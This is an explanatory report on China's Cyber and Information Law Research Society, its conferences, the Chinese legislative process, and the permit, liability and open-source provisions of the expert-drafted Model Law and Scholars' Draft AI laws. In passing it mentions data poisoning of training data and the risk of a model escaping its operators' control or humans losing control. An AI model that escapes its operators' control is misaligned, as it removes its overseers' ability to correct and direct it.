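# The annual meeting of China's Cyber and Information Law Research Society and the scholars' drafts of an AI law

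## The society, its annual meeting and the making of Chinese laws

The Cyber and Information Law Research Society (网络与信息法学研究会) is the section of the China Law Society that works on internet, data and AI law. It brings together law professors, judges, officials and company lawyers, and holds a national conference each year, the annual meeting (年会). Scholars from the same field have also written complete bills for a Chinese AI law. The two most important are the Model Law and the Scholars' Draft. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) first published the Model Law in August 2023, and a group from several law schools, including China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024. Both are expert drafts offered to the legislature and have no legal force.

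The society is closer to the Party and the courts than the English word "society" suggests. Whether its discussions can affect an eventual statute depends a good deal on its position in the Chinese system.

### The China Law Society and its research societies

The China Law Society defines itself in Article 1 of its charter (中国法学会, 2019) as a people's organisation under the leadership of the Communist Party. "People's organisation" (人民团体) is an official category that also includes the national trade union federation and the Women's Federation. Article 3 commits the society to the same political position as the Party's central leadership. Article 4 lets it run its activities independently, within the law and the charter. Its money comes from state appropriations, dues and donations.

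The China Law Society's national congress elected Chen Wenqing president in January 2025, according to Shenzhen University Law School's *Dean Xiong Wei Elected as Council Member* (2025). Chen headed the Party commission that oversees the courts, prosecutors and police at the time. Wang Hongxiang became executive vice president. The congress also amended the charter, so the article numbers given here refer to the 2019 text. The core definition has probably survived, since the law firm Han Kun described the society in nearly the words of the old Article 1 when writing about an event of July 2026.

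Under Article 9, the China Law Society takes part in research on national and local legislative plans, and helps those preparing laws by advising on, assessing, drafting and revising them. The article does not give it the right to submit bills to the legislature.

Most of the scholarly work happens in research societies, each devoted to one field, such as legislation, national security, or internet and data law. They hold conferences, run paper competitions and send advice upwards. The China Law Society supervises them closely. Under Article 42, national research societies need its prior consent to change leaders, amend their charters, hold important academic events or conduct exchanges with foreign lawyers. An annual meeting presumably counts as an important academic event and so needs this consent.

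The legal form of the cyber law society is less clear. Some research societies are legal persons in their own right. Others are internal branches, like the National Security Law Research Society founded in July 2026, which Han Kun described as a second-level branch under the China Law Society's unified leadership. The cyber law society's full name also includes "of the China Law Society", which suggests that it is a branch, though a name is weak evidence. The distinction seems to matter little, because Article 45 extends the supervision rules to the other national academic bodies in the China Law Society's charge.

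### Officers and members

The society's president is Jiang Wei, born in 1957, a former vice president of the Supreme People's Court. An encyclopedia entry, *Jiang Wei (jurist)*, still lists him in that court post. *2026人工智能全球治理会议在京举行* (Liu 刘, 2026), a more reliable account on the court's own website, lists him in July 2026 as president of the society and deputy director of the court's advisory committee. In 2024 he was also a vice president of the China Law Society.

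Zhou Hui, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, is the society's executive deputy secretary-general, according to Caixun's (财讯网) *面向“十五五”的数字法学创新发展* (2026), a report on a provincial meeting he attended as a guest. His post links the society's secretariat to the institution behind the Model Law.

The other officers have to be identified from academic profiles. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University is a vice president, according to the Digital Law Journal's *Weixing Shen*. Tsinghua University School of Law's *WU Weiguang* (2020) lists his colleague Wu Weiguang as a committee member.

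For the three universities that come up most often in discussions of the AI law, the evidence is thinner:

- **CUPL.** Liu Wenjie's faculty page, China University of Political Science and Law's *Prof. LIU Wenjie* (2022), lists membership of a "Chinese Cyberspace and Information Law Community". This is probably the society under a loose translation. It shows a member and no office.
- **Renmin University.** Jiang Wei studied there and spent years in its law faculty before his judicial career. That is a personal tie, and no current Renmin professor has a documented office.
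- **Peking University.** No officer is documented at all.

These gaps may well reflect poor record-keeping more than absence. Senior people from all three universities attend the same events as Jiang. The speakers at a Peking University forum in June 2024, for example, included a vice president of CUPL and a vice president of Renmin, according to Peking University Law School's *Peking University Center for Digital Law and 2024 Peking University Digital Law*. The organisers introduced both by their university titles, so it is unclear whether either holds a post in the society.

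The founding date and the size of the membership are also unclear. The society was holding annual meetings by 2017, when a Renmin-trained law scholar won a first prize for a paper, according to the scholar's profile on the academic site X-MOL. People who want to join the China Law Society itself apply to their local law society. They must accept the charter, keep to the "correct political direction", and have some legal training or experience and some ability to do research. How the cyber law society picks its own members is undocumented.

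### What happens at an annual meeting

The public record of the national meeting is thin for an event of its standing. The 2025 meeting was held jointly with the third Digital Rule of Law Conference (数字法治大会). Sichuan University's *中国法学会网络与信息法学研究会2025年年会暨第三届数字法治大会会议日程* (2025) announces the programme, but the page contains only a headline and a date, 12 October 2025, and names no speakers, panels or papers.

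So any step-by-step account has to rely on similar events. Three useful ones are a conference on global AI governance that the society held in July 2026, the November 2026 meeting of its sister body the Legislative Research Society, and the 2024 meeting of Jiangsu province's digital law society. They resemble each other enough that the national meeting probably follows the same order.

Chinese conference notices list the host (主办), whose event it is, separately from the organiser (承办), usually a university, which handles the practical work. The society hosted the July 2026 conference in Beijing, with the University of International Business and Economics as organiser. The Legislative Research Society used the same arrangement, with East China Normal University as organiser, according to Legal Daily's (法治日报) *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026). There is no record of who organised the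 cyber law society's 2025 meeting.

Authors submit papers in advance and a panel awards prizes. The 2017 prize shows that the national society has done this. The best figures come from Jiangsu, where the provincial society received 545 papers in 2024. Experts scored them anonymously and chose 70 for prizes (10 first, 20 second and 40 third), according to Southeast University School of Law's *The 2024 Annual Conference of the Digital Law Research Association of Jiangsu* (2025). It is not known whether the national society also judges papers anonymously or how many it receives.

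The annual meeting opens with speeches by a leader of the China Law Society, then the research society's president and a senior figure from the organising university. In July 2026 these were Wang Hongxiang, Jiang Wei and Huang Baoyin, the university's Party secretary. The speakers set out political priorities and name topics for research. News reports cover these speeches better than the rest of the meeting.

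When a council's term ends, the annual meeting also serves as a members' congress. The Legislative Research Society's congress in November 2026 began with a study session on a recent plenum of the Party's Central Committee. It then heard a report on the outgoing council's work, followed by the results of the election for the new one. More than 500 people attended, including members, paper authors and invited guests.

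A few senior speakers give keynotes to everyone, and then the meeting splits into parallel panels by topic. At the Jiangsu meeting, more than 40 people spoke or commented during an afternoon of panels, and the presenters included judges and prosecutors as well as academics. Commentators respond to the talks, and disagreement probably comes out there. The events often include a product launch. Legal Compass, an AI model for foreign-related law, was unveiled at the July 2026 conference, and Southeast University launched a legal model at the Jiangsu meeting.

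The annual meeting is usually followed by a news report. Liu's gives a paragraph each to Wang's and Jiang's speeches, then covers the keynotes and parallel forums in a couple of sentences without naming any panellists. This makes it hard to trace ideas into legislation, since clause-by-clause argument about a draft law would happen in the panels. Provincial reports can be much fuller, and the Jiangsu one summarises individual talks.

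The president of the Legislative Research Society told its 2026 congress that the society compiles special think-tank issues meant to turn research into reference material for legislation. The cyber law society may also compile such briefings after its meetings, but none is on the public record.

### The provincial societies

Several provinces and cities have their own digital law societies. Their meetings are easy to mistake for the national one because the names overlap, the topics are the same, and Jiang Wei often gives a speech.

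Provincial law societies supervise these bodies, which are not branches of the national society. Each provincial law society works under its province's Party committee, with guidance from the China Law Society. In June 2026, for example, Guangdong's Information and Communications Law Research Society became the Digital Law Research Society with the approval of the Guangdong Law Society. Wang Yanling was elected president of the research society at a meeting that Jiang and Zhou Hui attended as guests. Zhou gave a keynote on the history and future of AI law as a field.

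Translation makes the confusion worse. The English headline on the 2024 Jiangsu meeting places the provincial society under "the China Law Society", but the text below it correctly names the host as the Digital Law Research Society of the Jiangsu Law Society. The research society's president is Wang Lusheng of Southeast University. Chen (陈, 2026), in *专家学者共商智能体时代的数字法治与知识产权*, reported that more than 200 people attended the society's latest event, a working meeting combined with an intellectual property forum in Nanjing on 28 November 2026.

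Henan's society is the easiest to mistake for the national one because it has almost the same name. Henan University's *The Inaugural Meeting of the Henan Law Society Network and Information Law* describes a founding meeting of more than 200 people, hosted by the Henan Law Society. Shenzhen has had a city-level society since August 2024, according to Shenzhen University Law School's *Inaugural Meeting of the Shenzhen Digital Law Research Society Successfully Held* (2024). The safest way to tell whether an event is the national society's is to check whether the Chinese notice names 中国法学会网络与信息法学研究会 as the host (主办).

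### How a Chinese statute is made, and where an expert draft can enter

China's Legislation Law, which the National People's Congress (NPC) last amended in 2023, sets the procedure for making laws. The full NPC meets once a year and passes the most basic statutes. Its Standing Committee, which meets roughly every two months, passes most of the others.

The process normally starts with a plan. The Standing Committee adopts a five-year legislative plan and a yearly legislative work plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, also has a yearly plan, and the statutes it lists are supposed to match those in the Standing Committee's plans. A listing usually means that an official body is expected to prepare a text, but it does not guarantee that the text will be ready that year, or at all.

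The ministry responsible for the field then often writes the first official draft, though an NPC committee or the Standing Committee's staff can take over drafting when a law involves several ministries. A ministry's draft goes to the Ministry of Justice, which consults other departments and revises it. The State Council then approves the draft at one of its executive meetings and submits it to the Standing Committee as a bill.

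The Standing Committee ordinarily considers a bill in three readings, each at a separate session. At the first reading, members hear an explanation of the bill and discuss it. Between readings, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff, does much of the detailed work. The Standing Committee normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment. It votes after the third reading, and the bill passes if a majority of all its members approve. The president then signs and promulgates the law. Simple or uncontroversial bills can pass in fewer readings.

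Scholars cannot start this procedure. Only a group of at least ten Standing Committee members or certain bodies, including the State Council, the Supreme People's Court and the NPC's special committees, may submit a bill to the Standing Committee. An expert draft, however complete, is therefore legally only a suggestion, and no official has to respond to it.

A scholars' draft can still enter the legislative process by other routes. Before a law is on any legislative plan, scholars can use a full draft to argue that the subject is ready for legislation. They can also persuade NPC deputies to take it up. Thirty deputies together may propose a bill to the full congress, though such bills usually go to a committee for study and seldom reach a vote. The drafting stage seems to be the best opportunity. For technical subjects, the Legislation Law lets the drafting body bring in experts, or commission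 them or a research institution to write the draft, so whole articles can pass from a scholar's text into the official one. Once the readings begin, experts can still comment in writing or at meetings called by the legislature, but mostly on wording that others have written.

Personal contact probably matters at every stage. Jiang Wei spoke at the June 2024 forum at Peking University, which was not a society event, as did Yang Heqing, who directed the economic law office of the Legislative Affairs Commission. Gao Fei, from the same office, chaired a round table on AI legislation. Zhou Hui and scholars from CUPL and Renmin discussed the shape of a possible AI law the same afternoon. The Legislative Research Society overlaps more closely with the legislature. Its president, Xu Anbiao, sits on the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between readings, whereas Jiang's official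 post is on the advisory committee of the Supreme People's Court.

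## What the meetings have discussed on AI regulation

Almost no public record exists of what speakers said about AI at the society's annual meetings from 2023 on. Fuller accounts exist for three other events: a conference the society hosted in July 2026, a Peking University forum in June 2024, and a panel at the Legislative Research Society's meeting in November 2023.

### The annual meetings since 2023

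The only information on the 2025 meeting is the programme title that Sichuan University posted on 12 October. The meeting probably followed within days or weeks, since organisers tend to circulate a programme shortly beforehand. Its place and theme are unknown. A panel on AI seems very likely because the society's president keeps naming AI as a research priority.

For 2024, too, only the title of the programme was found, in a list of notices on Sichuan University's site. The title pairs the annual meeting with the second Digital Rule of Law Conference. If the conference is yearly, the first was held in 2023, probably alongside that year's annual meeting. No date, place or speaker was found for either year.

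It is also unclear whether the society has held its 2026 annual meeting, as no report of one had appeared by early December. The 2019 meeting took place in mid-October and the 2025 programme came out in mid-October, so a meeting on the usual schedule would be over by now. The society may have postponed it or announced it only on WeChat, where Chinese academic bodies publish much of their news.

No report shows what scholars from CUPL, Peking University or Renmin University argued about AI law at any of these meetings. Scholars from all three have spoken on the subject elsewhere and may well have made the same arguments at the society's meetings.

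Jinan University's *JNU, Tencent Hold 2019 Annual Conference of China Law Society* (2019) reports that the university and the internet company Tencent jointly organised the meeting in Shenzhen on 13 and 14 October 2019. The theme was "development and security of the digital economy", with no mention of AI. Nearly 300 people from academia, the courts and government departments split into four sub-forums on policy, regulation and the growth of the industry.

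At the Guangdong provincial meeting in June 2026, the president, Jiang Wei, asked researchers to concentrate on the circulation of data, AI governance, the regulation of platform companies and digital reform of the courts, Caixun reported. Apart from AI governance, these are long-standing concerns of internet lawyers.

### The July 2026 conference on global AI governance

The society's best documented AI event was a one-day international conference rather than an annual meeting. It was held on 25 July 2026 at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing, and its theme was a "global compact" for the age of intelligent machines. Just over half of the speakers came from institutions outside mainland China.

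Most of the detail comes from the agenda, *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* (Cyber and Information Law Society of the China Law Society, 2026), which the meeting did not follow exactly. Wang Hongxiang of the China Law Society spoke at the opening, although the agenda does not list him. It does list Si Yanli, a deputy director of the Supreme People's Court's research office, but the court's news report does not mention a speech by Si.

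Wang spoke in general terms. He said AI raises problems that are new to older legal institutions because it develops quickly, people use it widely and its effects pass down a long chain.

According to Liu, Jiang described a move from generative AI to agents, systems that can make some decisions on their own, and said that legal governance of AI had to become more anticipatory, adaptive and coordinated. He asked the speakers to work on cross-border data, liability for harm that AI causes, and ways to prevent new kinds of risk. He also wanted countries to explore supervising cross-border platforms jointly and recognizing each other's AI safety standards.

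Mutual recognition would allow a developer whose system had met one country's standard to sell it in another without repeating the tests. Liu's report has no detail on which standards or countries Jiang had in mind. It is also unclear whether he meant safety, security or both, because the Chinese word 安全 covers both. A standard for 安全 could deal with data leaks or with a model escaping its operators' control. Anticipatory regulation would presumably mean setting duties before a risk has led to a series of court cases. That is a notable request from a former senior judge, though a short news report is weak evidence of how far he would take it.

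Eight keynotes followed the opening. Only three had titles on the agenda, all from speakers based outside the mainland:

- Rostam Neuwirth of the University of Macau compared how the EU and China regulate manipulation between humans and AI.
- Luca Belli of FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro took Brazil's attempt to build "AI sovereignty" through regulation and industrial policy.
- Benjamin Chen of the University of Hong Kong chose ethical decisions that people make through machines.

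The other five were Zhou Hanhua, the society's secretary-general; Wang Xixin of Peking University; Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center; the head of the People's Court Press; and Diao Yunyun, Tencent's vice president for legal affairs. Their subjects are unknown, so the agenda doesn't show what the society's leaders think. It does confirm two officers' positions that academic profiles leave unclear: Wang is a vice president of the society, and Zhang Jiyu of Renmin, who moderated an afternoon panel, is an executive deputy secretary-general. Peking and Renmin universities therefore both have people in the society's leadership.

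The afternoon had three panels and 27 speaking slots. The agenda lists all three panels in one room from 14:00 to 18:00, which would leave less than nine minutes per talk even without discussion. Liu called the panels parallel forums, so they may have been held in separate rooms.

Zhou Hui of CASS moderated the first panel, which compared national models of AI governance. Two of its eight talks dealt with finance. Lin Lin of the National University of Singapore discussed Singapore's rules for AI in finance, and Pierpaolo Marano of the University of Malta discussed the friction in European insurance markets between a general AI law and existing financial supervisors. Marano's topic is directly relevant to China because a comprehensive AI law there would have to fit around regulators that already have their own rules. Samm Sacks of the Paul Tsai China Center spoke about data governance for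 agents, and Gu Lingyun of Peking University's intelligence science school presented a framework that ties the governance of an agent to its level of autonomy. The other talks ranged from personal information to what Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University called private AI constitutionalism.

The second panel's title included "AGI, Risk Management, and the Future of Human–Machine Symbiosis." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Most of the announced talks were about more immediate topics. An official from Beijing's justice bureau was due to discuss the city's legal AI tools, and Frank Pasquale of Cornell was due to discuss the metaphors lawyers use for AI. Zhou Ruijue of UIBE was due to speak on liability for data poisoning, which means planting corrupted material in the data a model learns from. Three speakers had not announced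 a topic, including He Bo, who directs internet law research at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

The third panel, Zhang Jiyu's, was on soft law, meaning standards and guidelines without legal force. It was the natural place to discuss Jiang's idea about mutual recognition, and a standards researcher from the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade was due to speak on an unannounced topic. Only Li Haolin's title, for a talk on AI that imitates a human personality, mentioned standards as a regulatory tool. Other speakers' topics were consumer protection, industrial policy and Japan's copyright rules for AI training.

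### Peking University's forum of June 2024

The material above shows no disagreement, and the best source for that is Peking University's digital law forum of 8 June 2024. Jiang Wei was one of several links between the forum and the society. Wang Xixin directed the new centre that the forum inaugurated, and Zhou Hui and Zhang Xin of UIBE, who later moderated the July 2026 keynotes, took part in the first round table.

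Jiang spoke about when the law should intervene in AI, how far it should go and how well it can protect AI's development, but Peking University Law School's account lists these questions without his answers. Yang Heqing of the Legislative Affairs Commission gave a keynote on internet platforms. Yang said that governments depend on platforms' technology and data, so the two sides need a close partnership, and that platforms must stay neutral and transparent. Yang's colleague Gao Fei, who chaired the second round table, said only that AI legislation had to allow for uncertain technical development and varied challenges. In the published account, neither Yang nor Gao hinted at what an official bill might contain.

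The scholars were more forthcoming. Zhang Linghan of CUPL wanted a law as soon as possible to support industry, technical progress and China's position in international competition. Zhang said it would have to cover what existing statutes do not, including computing power, models and the relations between humans and machines. Zhou Hui agreed that a law was needed, arguing that the current rules conflict with one another and that a foundational law would help regulators act together. Zhou also wanted the law to set different responses for identified, expected and unanticipated risks, and to encourage development through measures such as incentives for open-source work. Both speakers came from institutions that worked on the expert drafts, so their support for a law was to be expected.

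Dai Xin of Peking University was much less enthusiastic about an AI law. Dai said that AI has no clear boundary and works more like the internet, as a tool that spreads into everything, so it is very hard to write a statute with real regulatory content. Dai still saw value in a framework law as a statement of principle, even if it was not very systematic, as long as it dealt with the important risks. Hu Ling, from the same faculty, opposed separate rules for the underlying models.

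The companies also disagreed with each other. Li Li of the online retailer JD.com favoured a declaratory framework law, which would help China take part in international rule-making. Wang Rong of Tencent's research institute thought it was too early for such a law, because the technology and business models were immature and existing regulation already covered most of the risks.

Nobody on record wanted to copy the EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. Ding Xiaodong of Renmin thought China could learn from the Act's classification system, but he objected to assessing AI systems in isolation, since AI is both a product and a service. Zhang Linghan thought the EU's risk assessments had not produced a workable general scheme. Zhou pointed instead to the United States, where the government regulates its own use of AI and supports the market by buying from it.

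### The legislation scholars' panel of November 2023

The Legislative Research Society should have been a better place for this argument, since its president, Xu Anbiao, was then a deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Commission. Its 2023 annual meeting was in Tianjin on 11 and 12 November, three months after the Model Law first came out. More than 400 people attended, and one of the six sub-forums was on science, technology and AI legislation.

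Dacheng's *The 2023 Annual Conference of the Legislative Research Association* (2023) describes the part of that sub-forum moderated by the law firm's director, Yuan Huazhi. Most of the six talks were about data or digital property. Hu Rongen of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law spoke on the legal nature of digital rights, He Qingzhou of Gansu University of Political Science and Law on local rules for the security of government data, and Tao Jing of Fuzhou University on the balance between ownership and copyright in digital products. Li Dianbiao of the Heilongjiang Academy of Social Sciences discussed legislation from the standpoint of ethics. AI came up mainly in the open discussion, where participants called for more legal research, sound regulatory policies and better ethics education.

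Dacheng mentions no expert draft in its account. Speakers in another part of the sub-forum may have discussed one, because its listed topics included "Theory and Practice of Artificial Intelligence Legislation". In 2026 the same society met under a much broader theme, building China's own body of knowledge about legislation, according to Legal Daily (法治日报).

### Recurring subjects and the place of severe risks

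Data is the only subject that comes up at every event with a usable record, though the questions have shifted somewhat. In 2023 and 2024 speakers spent a lot of time on who owns data. Wang Yi of Renmin told the Peking University forum that the initial allocation of property interests in data was the key to digital law, and Shi Jianzhong of CUPL wanted fewer barriers between the rights to hold, use and trade data. By July 2026 Jiang was asking about data that crosses borders.

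The meetings discussed liability in both 2024 and 2026, and much of the 2024 discussion was about limiting it. Wang Zheng of Alibaba's research institute proposed that developers of foundation models meet higher security standards in exchange for less liability. Regulators would then rely less on strict limits in advance and more on compensation afterwards. Li Li wanted a credible exemption for open-source developers. Hu Ling thought that any such rule should depend on the field. Hu also wanted industry to form technical standards from the bottom up, whereas Jiang proposed agreements between countries two years later.

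AI agents are the newest of the recurring subjects, though they had come up before the July agenda. Ma Xiujun, a computer scientist at Peking University, told the 2024 forum that agents might one day outnumber people and that regulation should cover the interactions between them. Ma suggested preparing the rules in advance and combining them with technical experiments.

Severe risks got little attention by comparison. None of the 23 announced talk titles in July 2026 mentioned AGI, catastrophe or loss of human control. The closest was a joint talk by Zhu Yan of MIT's AI Risk Repository and Liem Guan of the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, on how Western assumptions influence the understanding of AI safety in China. Gu's work on autonomy levels could also be relevant to loss of control, depending on what the framework requires at the top level. In 2024 Zhang Ping of Peking University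 suggested a national AI safety research institute, but the published summary links the idea to international coordination and does not specify which dangers the institute would study.

Titles are weak evidence of what a talk covered, and twelve of the July speaking slots had none. Jiang's "new kinds of risk" and Zhou Hui's unanticipated risks might both include loss of control. But lawyers and judges would probably focus first on harms that lead to a lawsuit or a regulator's order, and nearly all the recorded talks were about such harms.

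## What the scholars' draft AI laws would require

The two main expert drafts are far more specific than anything on record from the meetings. Both cover AI as a whole and apply to foreign companies whose systems affect China's security or its people (Article 2 in each). They differ mostly in when the state intervenes. Under the Model Law, a company may need a permit before it starts building a system. The Scholars' Draft has no permit scheme of its own but sets extra duties for systems that regulators classify as critical.

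### Authors and versions

A CASS research group led by Zhou Hui wrote the first Model Law and released version 1.0 on 16 August 2023, according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)*. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives the Chinese text beside an English translation organised by the research group Concordia AI. This version has 73 articles in seven chapters, which run from principles and industrial support through permits and company duties to penalties. Article numbers for the Model Law refer to version 1.0 and may differ in later versions.

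Three revisions followed:

- **Version 1.1** came out on 7 September 2023. Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) mentions safety and the division of responsibilities as its subjects, without listing changes.
- **Version 2.0** came out on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 universities and academies and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The main additions concerned open-source AI and intellectual property, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported.
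- **Version 3.0** is dated 28 June 2025 and has 30 listed authors. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, describe new protections for whistleblowers, rights for end users, support for small companies and a "safe harbor" that limits the liability of generative AI services.

Version 3.0 is the latest known version. The phrase "second iteration" in its online description is probably left over from the similar entry for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024).

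The Scholars' Draft appeared on 16 March 2024 and has 96 articles in nine chapters. No revised version has surfaced. Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) credits the draft to seven law schools, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) lists six university scholars and one engineer as authors. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law is listed first. The other scholars are at Northwest, East China and Southwest universities of political science and law, Beihang University, and Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. The engineer, Cheng Ying, works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

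In October 2026 a third group, made up of Zhejiang University's law school and three institutes, published version 1.0 of its own draft. People interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Those complaints also apply to parts of the Model Law.

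### The Model Law's negative list

The negative list (Articles 23 to 32) is the Model Law's main regulatory tool. Anyone who wants to develop or provide a listed product needs a permit first. For products not on the list, the provider only has to file basic information with the authorities.

A permit applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge, so a foreign developer would need a Chinese subsidiary. The applicant also needs staff who specialise in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The regulator has 10 working days for a first check and 45 days from accepting the application to decide, with a possible 10-day extension. Permit holders must apply again if a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the system's risk (Article 29), so a developer that updates its model every few months could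 have to apply often.

Version 1.0 doesn't specify what goes on the list. Article 23 requires the regulator to weigh AI's economic and social importance, and the damage that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally used the system. The second factor is poorly suited to a system that causes harm on its own while a lawful operator runs it.

This vagueness was the main complaint in Webster and Zhou, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a set of expert comments that Stanford's DigiChina project published alongside the translation. Mingli Shi warned that a long or unclear list could still hold back the technology, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the list's relationship to existing ethics reviews was also unclear. Article 73 helps a little by requiring the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect.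 The published descriptions of versions 2.0 and 3.0 keep the list but don't give criteria for it.

Duties for AI that is not on the list are lighter. Developers and providers must test a system's security before release (Article 33). Providers must, when asked, explain decisions that strongly affect a user (Article 36). They must also keep risk records for three years (Article 38) and audit their systems at least every two years (Article 46). Within 10 working days after launch, they must submit a filing that includes a safety self-assessment (Article 44).

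Version 2.0 cut back the filing duty. Only off-list providers above a certain number of users would have to file, and pure research and development would be exempt, Zhou Hui explained in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' May 2024 symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*. Zhou gave no figure for the threshold.

The change does less to reduce the overlap that Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out. Companies already carry out assessments and make filings under China's data laws, and the Model Law would add more. Cheng Ying reported in the 2024 symposium that companies struggled to separate the evaluation of large models from ethics review, so the problem exists even without an AI law. Version 3.0 proposes checking whether new and existing rules suit AI as it develops, which might eventually expose duplicate requirements but would not by itself remove them.

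### A national AI office

Article 12 of the Model Law would put a new National AI Office in charge. It would write rules and standards, monitor risks and investigate violations (Article 51). It could also summon a company after an incident and order it to suspend the activity concerned (Article 54).

The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing water", where several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Shi doubted that a new office would be enough. China's privacy law gives the internet regulator a coordinating role, yet supervision is still split among several ministries. Shi argued that lawmakers would have to give the AI office concrete powers and limit those of existing agencies. Qiheng Chen thought lawmakers could not divide those powers until they had decided which harms from AI existing laws cannot handle.

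Version 2.0 describes the office's duties in more detail and adds an ethics committee, but Zhou Hui mentions no cuts to other agencies' powers in his account of it. The Scholars' Draft leaves supervision with existing departments, under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 and 59). This would avoid a dispute over agencies' powers and be easier to pass, but it would probably preserve much of the overlap.

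### Open source and liability in the Model Law

Chen also objected that version 1.0 had no separate rules for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers who cannot afford constant compliance work. Article 16 encourages open-source platforms and communities, but no clause reduces their duties.

Zhou Hui said Version 2.0 includes special compliance guidelines, government purchasing of open-source products and, under certain conditions, reduced or waived liability for people who provide AI free and open source. How much this would help depends on the conditions, which Zhou didn't spell out.

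Article 66 requires a developer or provider to pay for harm if it failed in its duties under the law, unless it can prove it was not at fault. Serious violations carry fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). A company with an effective compliance programme could escape administrative punishment and, in criminal cases, possibly prosecution (Article 69).

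The penalty clauses in version 1.0 look hastily drafted. Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51 but omits the security test in Article 33. Article 63, on working without a permit, cites the clause on answering the public's questions instead of the permit rule. These are probably slips, but omitting Article 33 would matter a good deal if the draft became law with that error.

### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

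The Scholars' Draft reserves its heavier duties for "critical AI". Article 50 covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general models on which others build products) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft gives no figures for these thresholds, so it leaves regulators nearly as much discretion as the negative list does.

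Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security unit, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year and prepare for emergencies (Articles 51 to 56). Regulators would identify critical AI systems, inspect them at random and run drills (Article 62).

All developers and providers, critical or not, must assess security risks, bias and effects on the public before release (Article 42). Developers must also improve the quality of training data (Article 45). Providers must explain what a product does and what its limitations are (Article 33), act against users who break the law (Article 46) and label AI-generated content (Article 48).

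Users have fewer duties. They must not remove those labels or use bots to manipulate consumer opinion (Article 73), and they must disclose AI's role when they claim copyright or a patent for AI-generated content (Article 36). Employers may not dismiss or punish workers on AI's judgement alone (Article 37).

Article 24 lets developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Developers must also mark the source conspicuously, which could be very hard with a training set drawn from millions of documents.

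Cheng argued in the symposium that Chinese developers needed the exception because they relied mostly on foreign open datasets, while copyright kept them from good commercial and academic data at home. Version 2.0 of the Model Law proposes something similar, combining fair use with statutory licences, which normally let people use a work without permission if they pay a fee. MLex's undated report *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated proposal, probably version 3.0, that would clarify fair use for training open-source foundation models.

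Articles 14 to 31 set out what the state would do. The state would plan computing infrastructure, give small companies access to public computing power, open up government data and offer tax credits to key projects. If an operator could no longer run its computing centre, the authorities could appoint a replacement (Article 16).

The liability rules also favour developers, at least outside critical AI. An ordinary provider is liable if it has failed in its duties, while a provider of critical AI is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault (Article 85). When a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, the provider is not liable if it had no earlier reason to know of the infringement and acts promptly after a complaint, for example by blocking a prompt (Article 87). Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover (Article 82), slightly above the Model Law's ceiling, but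 good compliance can reduce or cancel them (Article 93).

### Zhang Linghan's case for a law that promotes development

In the 2024 symposium, Zhang Linghan starts from the view that China is a leading country but still catching up. Zhang borrows a phrase from a report of Premier Li Qiang's 2023 meeting with German business leaders, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang therefore argues that an AI law should help supply computing power, algorithms and data, and should tolerate some mistakes by companies. The category of critical AI fits this argument because concentrating duties on a few systems reduces the burden on everyone else.

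Zhang also expects regulators to keep adjusting the categories as the technology changes, which requires a fairly general statute. Zhang's longer article in the journal 法律科学 the same year covers the logic and structure of China's AI legislation. In the symposium, two co-drafters explained how such a law could work as a set of general provisions. Zheng Zhifeng wanted common rules first, then short clauses on typical uses, leaving room for later laws on matters such as data property rights. Cheng thought the articles should be broad, with separate legislation for fields like medicine and self-driving cars.

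The drafters emphasized different goals. Zhao Jingwu and a colleague at Beihang called innovation the law's first goal and said scholars often overlooked it. Yang Jianjun wanted safety addressed throughout the statute. The text has many provisions on both, though its support for industry consists largely of state promises that companies could not easily enforce.

### One model, one hospital

Suppose a Chinese company sells access to a general-purpose model, and a hospital's doctors use it to suggest diagnoses. The table is based on version 1.0 of the Model Law.

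| Stage | Model Law | Scholars' Draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company develops the model | Permit first, if the model is on the negative list (Art. 24) | No permit unless another law requires one (Art. 49) |
| Company prepares the release | Security test, safety evaluation and ethics review (Arts. 33, 39, 40) | Risk assessment, plus safety measures for general-purpose AI (Arts. 42, 77) |
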